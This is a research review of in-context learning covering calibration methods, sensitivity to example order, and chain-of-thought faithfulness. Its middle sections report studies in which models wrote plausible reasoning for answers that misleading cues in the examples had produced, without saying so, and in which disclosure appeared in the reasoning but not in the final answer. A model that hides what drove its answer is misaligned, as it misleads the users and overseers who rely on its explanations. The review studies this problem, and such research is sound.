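Contextual calibration depends on "N/A" being neutral, and sometimes it isn't. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that calibrating the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J with "N/A" made it lean towards "positive" on sentiment tests. They also identified a bias that "N/A" cannot reveal. In a task that involved classifying tweets as "hate" or "neutral", GPT-J rated the two labels about equally likely after random English words. After random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%. The tweets' vocabulary alone was enough to produce this effect, which they called domain-label bias.

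Their remedy, domain-context calibration, measures the baseline on 20 nonsense texts of average length, made of random words from the test inputs. It averages the label probabilities over these texts and divides by that average as before. On three sets of tweets with strong domain-label bias, GPT-3 with eight examples had a macro-F1 score of 47.4. (Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, so a model that ignores a class scores badly.) Contextual calibration raised the score to 49.8, and domain-context calibration raised it to 61.8. Doubling the number of examples to 16 without calibration raised it only to 48.0.

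Nonsense texts cause a new problem when the input has two parts. QNLI, for instance, asks whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two parts match, which may itself suggest that the answer is yes. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found that this distorted the baseline, and that random words did too. They measured the baseline on real test inputs, without their labels. For a batch of M inputs x₁, …, x_M, batch calibration chooses the label with the highest value of

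log p(y | x, C) − (1/M) × Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ, C)

A label's high score on one input does not count in its favour if it scores highly on every input. About ten inputs were enough for a good estimate. The table shows percentage accuracy for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

| Test and model | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, small model | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
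| QNLI, small model | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
| Average of 13 tests, small model | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| Average of 13 tests, large model | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

On the small model, both older methods made the average worse. Batch calibration did best on average, and with it the order of the examples made little difference on one test of whether one sentence follows from another. But it lowered the large model's accuracy by about three points on each of two tests of recognising paraphrases. If most inputs in a batch really belong to one class, the average score for that class will be high partly because of real evidence, and subtracting it removes some of that evidence along with the bias.

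All three methods can correct bias from the examples and the model's preference for common words, because both affect the baseline. Domain-context and batch calibration can also correct bias from the vocabulary of the test inputs.

### Examples can also reduce label bias

A model's accuracy can improve while it still favours one label. Reif and Schwartz (2024) therefore measured label bias separately in *Beyond Performance*, testing ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. One of their measures compares accuracy across classes. If a model gets 90% of the "yes" questions right but only 30% of an equal number of "no" questions, its overall accuracy is 60%, and each class is 30 points from that figure. Its score is 30/60, or 0.5. A model equally accurate on both classes would score 0.

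With two or fewer examples, every model scored 0.6 or above on average. With eight, the score fell to about 0.4, and adding more examples made little further difference. So although the labels and order of particular examples can bias a model, these models were less biased overall with several examples than with none.

Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped in many cases, but usually not when an instruction-tuned model had eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz did better by estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the examples in the prompt, which have known labels and are real instances of the task.

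### Why calibration does not suit long reasoning

All these methods need a probability for every possible answer. A sentiment test has two possible answers, so it requires only two probabilities, but some commercial services return text without probabilities. An open question has no fixed list of answers to compare.

A chain of thought makes the calculation harder still. If r is a possible chain, the probability of an answer is

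p(y | x, C) = Σᵣ p(r | x, C) × p(y | r, x, C)

There are far too many possible chains to add up. Measuring the answer's probability after the model has written one chain doesn't help, because by then the reasoning has usually determined the answer. If the examples led the model to choose a bad method in its first line, adjusting the probability of the final number won't correct the method. "N/A" doesn't help either, because it gives the model nothing to reason about.

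For free-text answers, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's probabilities for only the first token. This worked because the answers were short and the first token nearly determined the rest. Zhou and colleagues left text generation to future work.

### How far have the effects shrunk?

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the order of examples affects the scores of 15 models, including GPT-5-nano. Each test used ten sets of examples in ten orders. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. With ten orders, a standard deviation of two points usually means that the best order scores about six points higher than the worst.

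This is far below the 39-point gap in the small GPT-3, but that was an extreme case. Lu and colleagues also used two of the tests, which allows a rough comparison. The figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Model | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
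| GPT-5-nano | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The two teams used different numbers of examples, so small differences between their results mean little. Even so, order sensitivity has clearly not fallen steadily with each generation. GPT-5-nano varied more on both tests than the largest GPT-3 did, although it varied by only 1.0 point on GSM8K's word problems. Li and colleagues did not test the full-sized GPT-5 or any Claude model. They also measured only the overall effect of order, so we can't tell from their figures how much of it is due to recency.

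Trying up to 128 orders of the examples on a few hundred labelled questions was enough to find a nearly optimal one. But the best order for GSM8K was no better than average on MATH, so the search has to be repeated for each task.

Order may matter more when the examples include long reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried five random orders of up to 128 worked examples. Order made little difference on classification, but they reported that it made more difference on mathematics as they added examples. When they repeated the experiment with new examples, the results only partly supported this trend. On number theory, the standard deviation for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.4 with 128, but for the reasoning model Qwen3-14B it went from 0.9 to 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, varied by 3.6 to 8.1 points on geometry.

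Recent models can still favour one label heavily after seeing examples. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could infer students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o recognised 112 of 114 "sensing" learners but none of the 39 "intuitive" ones, slightly worse than if it had always answered "sensing". On another pair of labels, the examples reversed the preference GPT-4o had shown without them. These results do not isolate majority-label bias from other causes, and the conversations may have contained too little evidence of learning style. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), which predicts how people travel, reports that examples instead made predictions more balanced between common and rare classes, although more advanced models needed this help less.

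In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models lopsided sets of examples for judging whether reasoning steps were correct. They gave the same examples to a separate prediction model trained on tables of data, using a language model only to convert the text into numbers. The prediction model's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) was 14.5 points higher, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use when prompted directly. Majority-label bias is one likely reason, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the prediction model also did better in the main comparison.

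Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) ran the most direct recent test of calibration in *TriCalRAG*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B whether excerpts from four sets of computer logs showed a fault. Exactly half of the excerpts did. They called a result skewed if the model reported a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases. For each kind of prompt, the table shows how many of the eight combinations of model and log set were skewed.

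| Prompt | No calibration | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three examples similar to the case | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Neither removing the two fixed examples nor calibration reduced the skew much. Batch calibration centres the average score, but a few extreme scores can move the average so far that most cases still fall on one side of it. The skew disappeared when Patel and colleagues retrieved the three past incidents most similar to each new case and used them as the examples. Calibration applies the same correction to every case, whereas the retrieved examples give the model new evidence about each case.

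## Can correct examples distort reasoning, and does the model say so?

Zhao and colleagues found majority-label and recency bias in answers of a few words, with no reasoning to inspect. If the model writes a chain of thought first, that text might show whether the examples influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave language models, including GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the few-shot examples so that the right one was always (A).

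When models saw correct examples whose answer was always (A), they wrote reasoning that justified (A) on a new question, without mentioning the pattern. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports this result.

Suppose three examples about planets, rivers and kings all have the answer (A). The next question is which weighs more, (A) a litre of olive oil or (B) a litre of water. A model biased towards (A) might write that oil is thicker than water, so a litre of it weighs more. This is false, since oil floats on water, but a reader who didn't know that would find the argument reasonable. Even a reader who spotted the mistake would have no reason to connect it with the order of the options. Checking the examples one by one wouldn't help either, because each is correct.

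An experimenter has to ask the same question again, with the correct answers in the examples spread across the options, to detect the bias. Chua and colleagues call an explanation faithful if someone reading it can correctly predict how the model will respond to other relevant inputs. The argument about thick oil implies that the model would choose oil however the options in the examples were ordered. If the model chooses water when that order is mixed, the explanation was unfaithful.

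### Biased answers and biased reasoning

A changed answer does not prove that the reasoning changed. The model might correctly reason that water is heavier and then write "(A)" anyway. Chua and colleagues looked at both the answers and the reasoning of GPT-3.5, using nine kinds of misleading cue. Three of these were in the examples:

- A black square stood next to the right option in each example, and next to a wrong option in the final question.
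- The examples asked whether a bet had been worth taking, given the odds. The good bets had all won and the bad ones had all lost, but in the final question the outcome went against the odds.
- One example had a wrong label, and the final question repeated that example. The prompt warned that labels might be wrong.

The examples in the first two tests were all correct. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer that the cue suggested than it did without the cue. The last two columns are for versions of the model with further training.

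| Cue | GPT-3.5 | After ordinary further training | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcomes of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| One wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |

Chua and colleagues read 1,040 answers that followed a cue, from all three versions of the model. None of the reasoning mentioned the influence of a cue in the examples. Even when a user had openly suggested the wrong answer, GPT-3.5's reasoning mentioned the suggestion's influence only 4% of the time.

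They also checked whether the biased reasoning was coherent, meaning free of contradictions and supportive of the final answer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, 27.2% of all GPT-3.5's chains of thought were both biased and coherent. One question asked what was likely to produce stronger economic growth, and the wrong label pointed to "a falling stock of capital goods" rather than investment tax credits. The bias clearly affected GPT-3.5's reasoning in one response, which argued that a falling stock could be a sign that businesses were investing in newer, more efficient technology. The 27.2% figure combines bias from cues in the examples with bias from other cues.

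We can't tell from the text alone how the bias got there, because two different processes would produce the same paragraph about capital goods. GPT-3.5 may have constructed the steps to justify a predetermined answer, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls post-hoc reasoning. Or the examples may have led it into a bad first step, and the answer followed from that step.

The consistency training in the table is meant to remove the influence, not to make the model disclose it. Chua and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write reasoning for ordinary prompts, then trained it to produce the same reasoning when a user suggested a randomly chosen answer. The training included no misleading few-shot examples, but it still made the model less sensitive to them. But it did not make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

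### Do reasoning models disclose the influence?

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran similar tests on three reasoning models. They considered only cases where a cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue suggested. Another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged that the cue had changed the answer. Merely repeating the cue did not count. The table shows the percentage of switched answers for which the model acknowledged the cue's influence.

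| Cue | Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares in the examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is…" | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The reasoning models mentioned the squares much more often than the others, but DeepSeek-R1 did not mention them in three quarters of the cases where they had changed its answer. White squares, which Chua and Evans added in case the models had seen the black-square test in training, gave similar results. With a wrongly labelled example, the Gemini model mentioned the example's influence 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best model without reasoning training.

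All three reasoning models disclosed the professor's opinion more often than the squares, but the inserted answer less often, so models aren't always worse at disclosing cues from examples. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the models almost never acknowledged that the question had changed their answer. Chua and Evans suggest that training may have made some influences more acceptable to mention than others.

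A model that disclosed the squares could still reason soundly about the question itself. In one response, Gemini wrote "even though my calculation shows (A) is correct" and then chose the marked option. The examples had biased its final choice but not its calculation. The choice had some justification, since the square had marked the right answer in every example. Readers of such a response can see why the model chose its answer, even if the answer is wrong.

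Chua and Evans suspect that training on human preferences discourages disclosure. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores whole responses, including the reasoning. A response that openly follows a professor's opinion may score lower than one that argues confidently for the same answer. Without access to the developers' reward models, they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that gave the same answer. Excluding draws, the response without disclosure scored higher in 63% of Gemini's pairs and 71% of Qwen's. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, which would not penalise disclosure in this way. This evidence is indirect, but a lack of instructions doesn't seem to be the problem, since asking the models without reasoning training to include all relevant factors made no significant difference.

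### Tests with other hints

In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). These figures are averages across six kinds of hint, so they don't show how often either model would disclose the influence of examples.

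Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. None of the hints were in examples. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 74.8% of the time, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. The measured rate also depends on the judging method. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged its reasoning, but 98.9% with a combination of keyword matching and three other models.

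One of Young's hints helps to interpret the "always (A)" experiment. Young moved a wrong option into position (A), without any examples to suggest that (A) was right. Only 186 of 5,976 answers (3%) switched to it. Chua and Evans found that 1% to 5% of answers switched anyway, because of randomness or small changes to the prompt. Position alone therefore had little or no effect on these models, which suggests that the pattern in the examples caused most of the effect in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different models, though, so the comparison is indirect.

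A model may also disclose a hint in its chain of thought without telling the user. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against judging faithfulness by whether a model discloses a hint, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. This seems right for individual steps. If an example leads a model to a false premise, and the premise leads to the answer, the chain accurately reports the step from premise to answer. But it omits the step from example to premise, which a reader needs to know whether the examples are distorting the answers.

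### Correct examples that make answers worse

The squares and the repeated (A)s are artificial patterns. Qiu and colleagues, whose test with reversed film reviews came up earlier, asked whether correct examples can do harm without such a pattern. Let g be the rule that gives the right answer to each input. An example with input xᵢ and answer yᵢ is correct if yᵢ = g(xᵢ). Its usefulness depends on the other examples and the questions that follow. If D is the whole set of examples and R is the model's error rate on those questions, then

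usefulness of example i = R(D without i) − R(D)

If the error rate is 10% with an example and 7% without it, the example's usefulness is −3 points, even if its answer is correct.

Qiu and colleagues then describe the prompt as a mixture. Let P₀ be the distribution of ordinary examples, P₁ that of altered ones, and ρ the share of examples that they altered. The evidence in the prompt is

P_ρ = (1 − ρ) × P₀ + ρ × P₁

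Both distributions follow the same rule g, so the examples still identify the task correctly. But a model may also infer from them what kind of input is typical, which features matter and how to handle distractions. As ρ rises, these inferences increasingly fit the altered examples, while the test questions stay ordinary.

A model may weight some examples more than others, so its effective mixture can differ from ρ. If half of the examples are altered and each of those has twice the influence of an ordinary one, the altered examples account for two thirds of the total influence. Qiu and colleagues do not measure these weights directly, and they offer the formula to explain the results, not as a full account of how a model works.

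They altered the examples differently for each task. For sentiment, they changed the meaning of a review and updated its label to match. For logic puzzles, they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises, but kept the original reasoning and answer. For word problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there were. The table shows percentage accuracy on unaltered questions, by the share of examples altered. Each prompt had 32 examples for sentiment, eight for logic and 16 for word problems.

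| Task and model | No examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Hard logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
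| Hard logic, Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| Hard logic, Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| Complex word problems, Llama-2-7B | – | 50.5 | 46.8 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 28.2 |
| Complex word problems, Llama-2-70B | – | 53.4 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 56.9 | 55.9 |

(The 98.2% that Qiu and colleagues' text gives as Llama-3.1-8B's starting point on sentiment is its score without examples. With 32 unaltered examples it scored 98.9%.)

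When all the sentiment examples were altered, 12 of the 15 models did worse than with no examples. Five of the 12 fell short by less than a point, but Llama-2-7B lost almost 40 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 32. On the logic puzzles, altered examples were usually still better than none. On the hard puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that beat its zero-shot score with unaltered examples but fell below it with altered ones. Gemma-4-31B scored slightly higher on the hard puzzles with no examples than with either kind.

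Using a larger model usually helped, but not always. With all the sentiment examples altered, Llama-2-13B scored 97.3% and Llama-2-70B scored 87.6%. On simple word problems, Llama-2-70B fell from 73.5% to 67.1%, while Llama-2-13B improved slightly.

Qiu and colleagues used two main controls for sentiment. In the first, described earlier, they replaced examples with irrelevant facts. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 95.1%, but Llama-2-7B fell to 85.6%, so part of the damage to Llama-2-7B may have come from losing relevant examples. In the second, they altered the test reviews in the same way as the examples. If the altered examples had simply confused the models, they should have hurt performance here too.

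| Accuracy on altered reviews | No examples | 32 ordinary examples | 32 altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

For most models, examples that matched the test reviews worked much better than ordinary ones, as the mixture account predicts. The middle column may matter more in practice, because those examples are the kind anyone might put in a prompt. They cut Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on unusual reviews by more than half. Qwen3.5-2B and the smallest Gemma-4 model don't fit the account, because matching examples made them much worse. The scores without examples are all multiples of 1/110, so the test probably used only about 110 reviews.

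The position of the altered examples also mattered, but the effect differed between models. When Qiu and colleagues altered 28 of the 32 examples, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% with the altered ones in random places and 58.1% with them at the end, which fits recency bias. When they altered 24, Llama-3.1-8B scored highest with the altered ones at the end (97.1%) and lowest with them at the start (83.4%).

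The sentiment results can't show whether the examples biased the models' reasoning, because the models answered with a single label and wrote no reasoning. They wrote out their reasoning for the logic and word problems, but Qiu and colleagues scored only the final answers. We therefore can't tell whether Llama-2-7B started to ignore relevant numbers after seeing 16 solutions that ignored irrelevant ones, or simply made more mistakes of other kinds. Qiu and colleagues also turned off Qwen3.5's extended reasoning, so its scores are weak evidence of how a reasoning model would respond.

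### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, provide clearer evidence that text in a prompt can change the structure of reasoning. They gave each model one or two failed attempts at the problem it had to solve, and told it to check them before writing its own solution. The attempts came from other runs of strong open-weight models. This differs from few-shot prompting, where each example is a different problem with its solution, presented as a pattern to follow. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

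| Model | AIME: no draft | One wrong draft | Two | GPQA: no draft | One wrong draft | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |

Cheng and colleagues used only problems that the models supplying the drafts sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left 13 of the 30 AIME problems and 132 of the 198 GPQA questions. The losses would probably be smaller on a full benchmark, because it also contains problems too easy for a draft to matter.

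To compare the reasoning itself, the researchers used the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 8, a wrong draft might be (8 − 4) × 7 − 1, which makes 27, and a correct solution is (8 − 4) × (7 − 1). Each expression forms a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches meet. The tree edit distance measures how much one tree has to change to become another. By this measure, the models' solutions were closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had seen no draft. A solution can resemble a wrong draft and still be correct, as in this example, but greater similarity together with lower accuracy suggests that the drafts influenced how the models reasoned as well as which answers they gave.

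Accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark except MMLU even when the model was told that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also looked at cases where the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those cases, the Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far worse. So a model can openly reject a piece of text in its chain of thought and still follow the text's structure, which a test of disclosure would not detect.

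These results don't prove that correct examples of other problems affect reasoning models in the same way, although these models might also copy from long worked solutions. The closest evidence comes from tests by Chua and Evans, in which a wrongly labelled example also gave the model a wrong answer to the same question.

Removing bad material from the draft worked better than warning the model about it. In one remedy, the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then used that strategy to keep only the draft's correct and useful steps. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on GPQA from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored without a draft. Cheng and colleagues also trained the same model to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only two points on AIME 2025, and it became worse at using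 correct drafts.

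## How do meta-prompts without examples work, and how well did they do?

As one remedy, Cheng and colleagues had the model write a general strategy before it read the flawed draft. A meta-prompt also leads the model to work out a strategy, but from the question alone, with no solved problem or draft to copy. Reynolds and McDonell proposed meta-prompts in 2021 without measuring their effect, and later researchers tested several versions on benchmarks.

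### Four illustrations with GPT-3

Reynolds and McDonell observed that a prompt designed for one type of task often worked much better than a general one, but took time to design by hand. They proposed having the language model do that work by expanding a short, general "metaprompt".

A model given the seed "This problem asks us to" will probably restate the problem, and people who restate a problem often go on to explain how to solve it. For the three pens, the model might write "find the price of twelve pens when three cost £2" and then show the working. Another seed, "For a problem like this," leads the model to consider what kind of problem it is.

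Two of the four published examples used the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." One, an analogy question, asked for a pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". GPT-3 continued with a four-step procedure: identify the relationship in the original pair, do the same for each option, choose the closest match, and eliminate poor fits if the answer isn't clear. A person could have written the same instructions for any analogy question. The example ends before GPT-3 chooses an answer.

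The other question was what f(f(3)) equals if f(x) = x × x. GPT-3 turned f(3 × 3) into 3 × 3 × 3 and got 27. It then worked out that f(3) is 9, but repeated 27. The right answer is 9 × 9 = 81.

The third example was a fill-in-the-blank template, which alternates between fixed text and text from the model. The fixed text introduced a one-by-one review of the options, starting with "fledgling : experience". GPT-3 defined both words but left out the point of the analogy, that a fledgling lacks experience as a braggart lacks modesty.

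In the last example, a story, the narrator types a question into an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer it, alive or dead, real or fictional. The narrator asks how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned (that it acts as people intend). The machine chooses Elon Musk, to the surprise of the narrator, who expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. The example ends as the narrator puts the question to Musk, so we don't learn whether this approach improved the answer. The model's choice of expert also determines which biases and assumptions enter the prompt, since, as Reynolds and McDonell noted, a well-known figure brings their own.

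### Why the reasoning has to come before the answer

A language model computes each token in one pass through its network. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model must work it out in that one pass. If it writes an intermediate result first, it can use that result in every later pass. GPT-3 scored poorly on MMLU's academic questions, barely above chance in some subjects. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that this was partly because the test format required an immediate answer.

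Reynolds and McDonell also warned that once the model has given a verdict, any later reasoning only rationalises it. They suggested delaying the verdict with phrases such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices". The f(f(3)) example looks like a case of such rationalising, since the correct value of f(3) did not change the 27 the model had already written. A single example can't establish the cause, but Wei and colleagues later found that reasoning placed after the answer gave no benefit.

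Delaying it creates a practical problem, because a program that marks the answers has to find each one in a text of unpredictable length. Their solution was to insert the words "Thus, the correct answer is" and let the model complete the sentence. To decide when, they calculated how likely the model was to write those words itself. If x is the prompt and r₁, …, rₜ are the tokens of reasoning so far, the signal is

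s(t) = P("Thus, the correct answer is" | x, r₁ … rₜ)

In the middle of a calculation, the phrase would be an odd continuation, so s(t) is low. It rises as the reasoning ends, and the researchers inserted the phrase where s(t) peaked.

Metaprompts also risk what Reynolds and McDonell called derailment. Everything the model writes becomes part of its own prompt, so one digression can lead to another. For this reason, they recommended templates with short blanks. They also said that researchers should test each metaprompt on a range of tasks and models, but they reported no such tests themselves. Their examples show that GPT-3 could expand a general sentence into a specific procedure, but not that this led to more correct answers.

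### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues made the missing measurements. They ran the model twice, once for the reasoning and once for the answer, so they didn't need to track a probability. They took the most probable token at each step, so the results involved no randomness.

Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests on OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the method and three others. MultiArith contains multi-step arithmetic word problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems. Where Kojima and colleagues specified the number of examples, the few-shot results are for eight.

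| Test and model | Plain zero-shot | Few-shot, answers only | Zero-shot "step by step" | Few-shot with chains of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith, text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.8 | 78.7 | 93.0 |
| GSM8K, text-davinci-002 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| AQuA, text-davinci-002 | 22.4 | – | 33.5 | 39.0 |
| GSM8K, PaLM (540 billion) | 12.5 | 17.9 | 43.0 | 56.9 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt produced far higher scores than giving eight examples without reasoning, but examples with reasoning scored higher still in every row. On GSM8K, two examples with reasoning reached 41.3%, barely more than the sentence alone, and a clear advantage required more examples. On MultiArith, two were enough to reach 84.8%.

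The two methods can also be combined. When Kojima and colleagues put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the reasoning in each of the eight examples, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48.7% to 51.5%. With PaLM, they also tried self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer. This raised zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K to 70.1%, compared with 74.4% for self-consistency with examples, and narrowed the gap from 13.9 points to 4.3.

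The few-shot prompts that won these comparisons used examples written for arithmetic. With examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, text-davinci-002 scored 27.0% on MultiArith, about 50 points lower than with the zero-shot sentence. On AQuA, which is also multiple-choice, it scored 31.9% with the same examples, only slightly lower than the 33.5% it scored with the sentence. A zero-shot prompt may therefore work better for someone who has no suitable examples or doesn't know what kind of question will come next.

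The sentence helped on puzzles too. Accuracy at joining the last letters of four names rose from 0.2% to 57.6%, and at tracking three shuffled objects from 31.3% to 52.4%. Some other gains are illusory. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score without the sentence was 12.7% or 54.3%, depending on the phrase used to obtain the answer. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asked where a well-used toy car was likely to be. The model's reasoning placed the car in a child's room, which would be in a house, and its answer was "house" instead of the expected "child's room".

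The model also failed in ways that Reynolds and McDonell had anticipated. Sometimes it only rephrased the question, or reached the right answer but kept going and changed it to a wrong one. When the prompt included examples, it made different mistakes, often failing on calculations that combined three numbers, such as (3 + 2) × 4.

Leaving out the examples made the exact wording of the instruction important. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith:

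| Sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| No added sentence | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 sentence worked well, with 72.2% accuracy. Shortening the best sentence from "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" lowered accuracy by 21 points, although a person would read the two as much the same request. A nonsense word didn't help, so the gain didn't come from just adding text. The best sentence was ineffective on small models.

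### A template for a whole family of problems

Zhang and colleagues write out the structure of a solution and leave its contents blank, whereas "think step by step" lets the model choose the steps. Their template for quadratic equations has the model identify the coefficients a, b and c, compute the discriminant b² − 4ac and apply the quadratic formula. A few-shot prompt would include worked solutions to particular equations, such as 3x² + 4x − 5 = 0, whose discriminant is 76. The template has no such numbers for a model to copy, and it is usually shorter than several full solutions. But whoever writes it has to know how to solve quadratics, and has to write a good procedure instead of choosing good examples.

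For MATH and GSM8K, they tested broader templates on two of Alibaba's Qwen base models, which had not gone through a separate stage of instruction tuning.

| Test | Model | "CoT" baseline | Meta-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen-14B | 24.8 | 28.9 |
| MATH | Qwen-72B | 35.2 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-14B | 61.3 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-72B | 78.9 | 83.5 |

The gains on MATH are too large to be due to chance, given its 5,000 test problems. GSM8K has only 1,319, so chance could plausibly explain the smaller model's 3.5-point gain there.

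The meaning of the gains depends on whether the baseline, labelled "CoT" (chain of thought), included examples. The two baseline scores for Qwen-14B are identical to those in *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) for the same model with eight examples on GSM8K and four on MATH. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to have copied the developers' few-shot results instead of running the prompts themselves. The baseline for Qwen-72B was probably few-shot too, but the report does not cover that model.

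If so, the two columns may differ in how the answers were marked as well as in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues marked the answers with their own program, which used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. A program that accepts 0.5 for ½ gives a higher score than one that doesn't, even if the model's mathematics is no better. This matters more on MATH, where many answers are expressions, than on GSM8K, where they are whole numbers.

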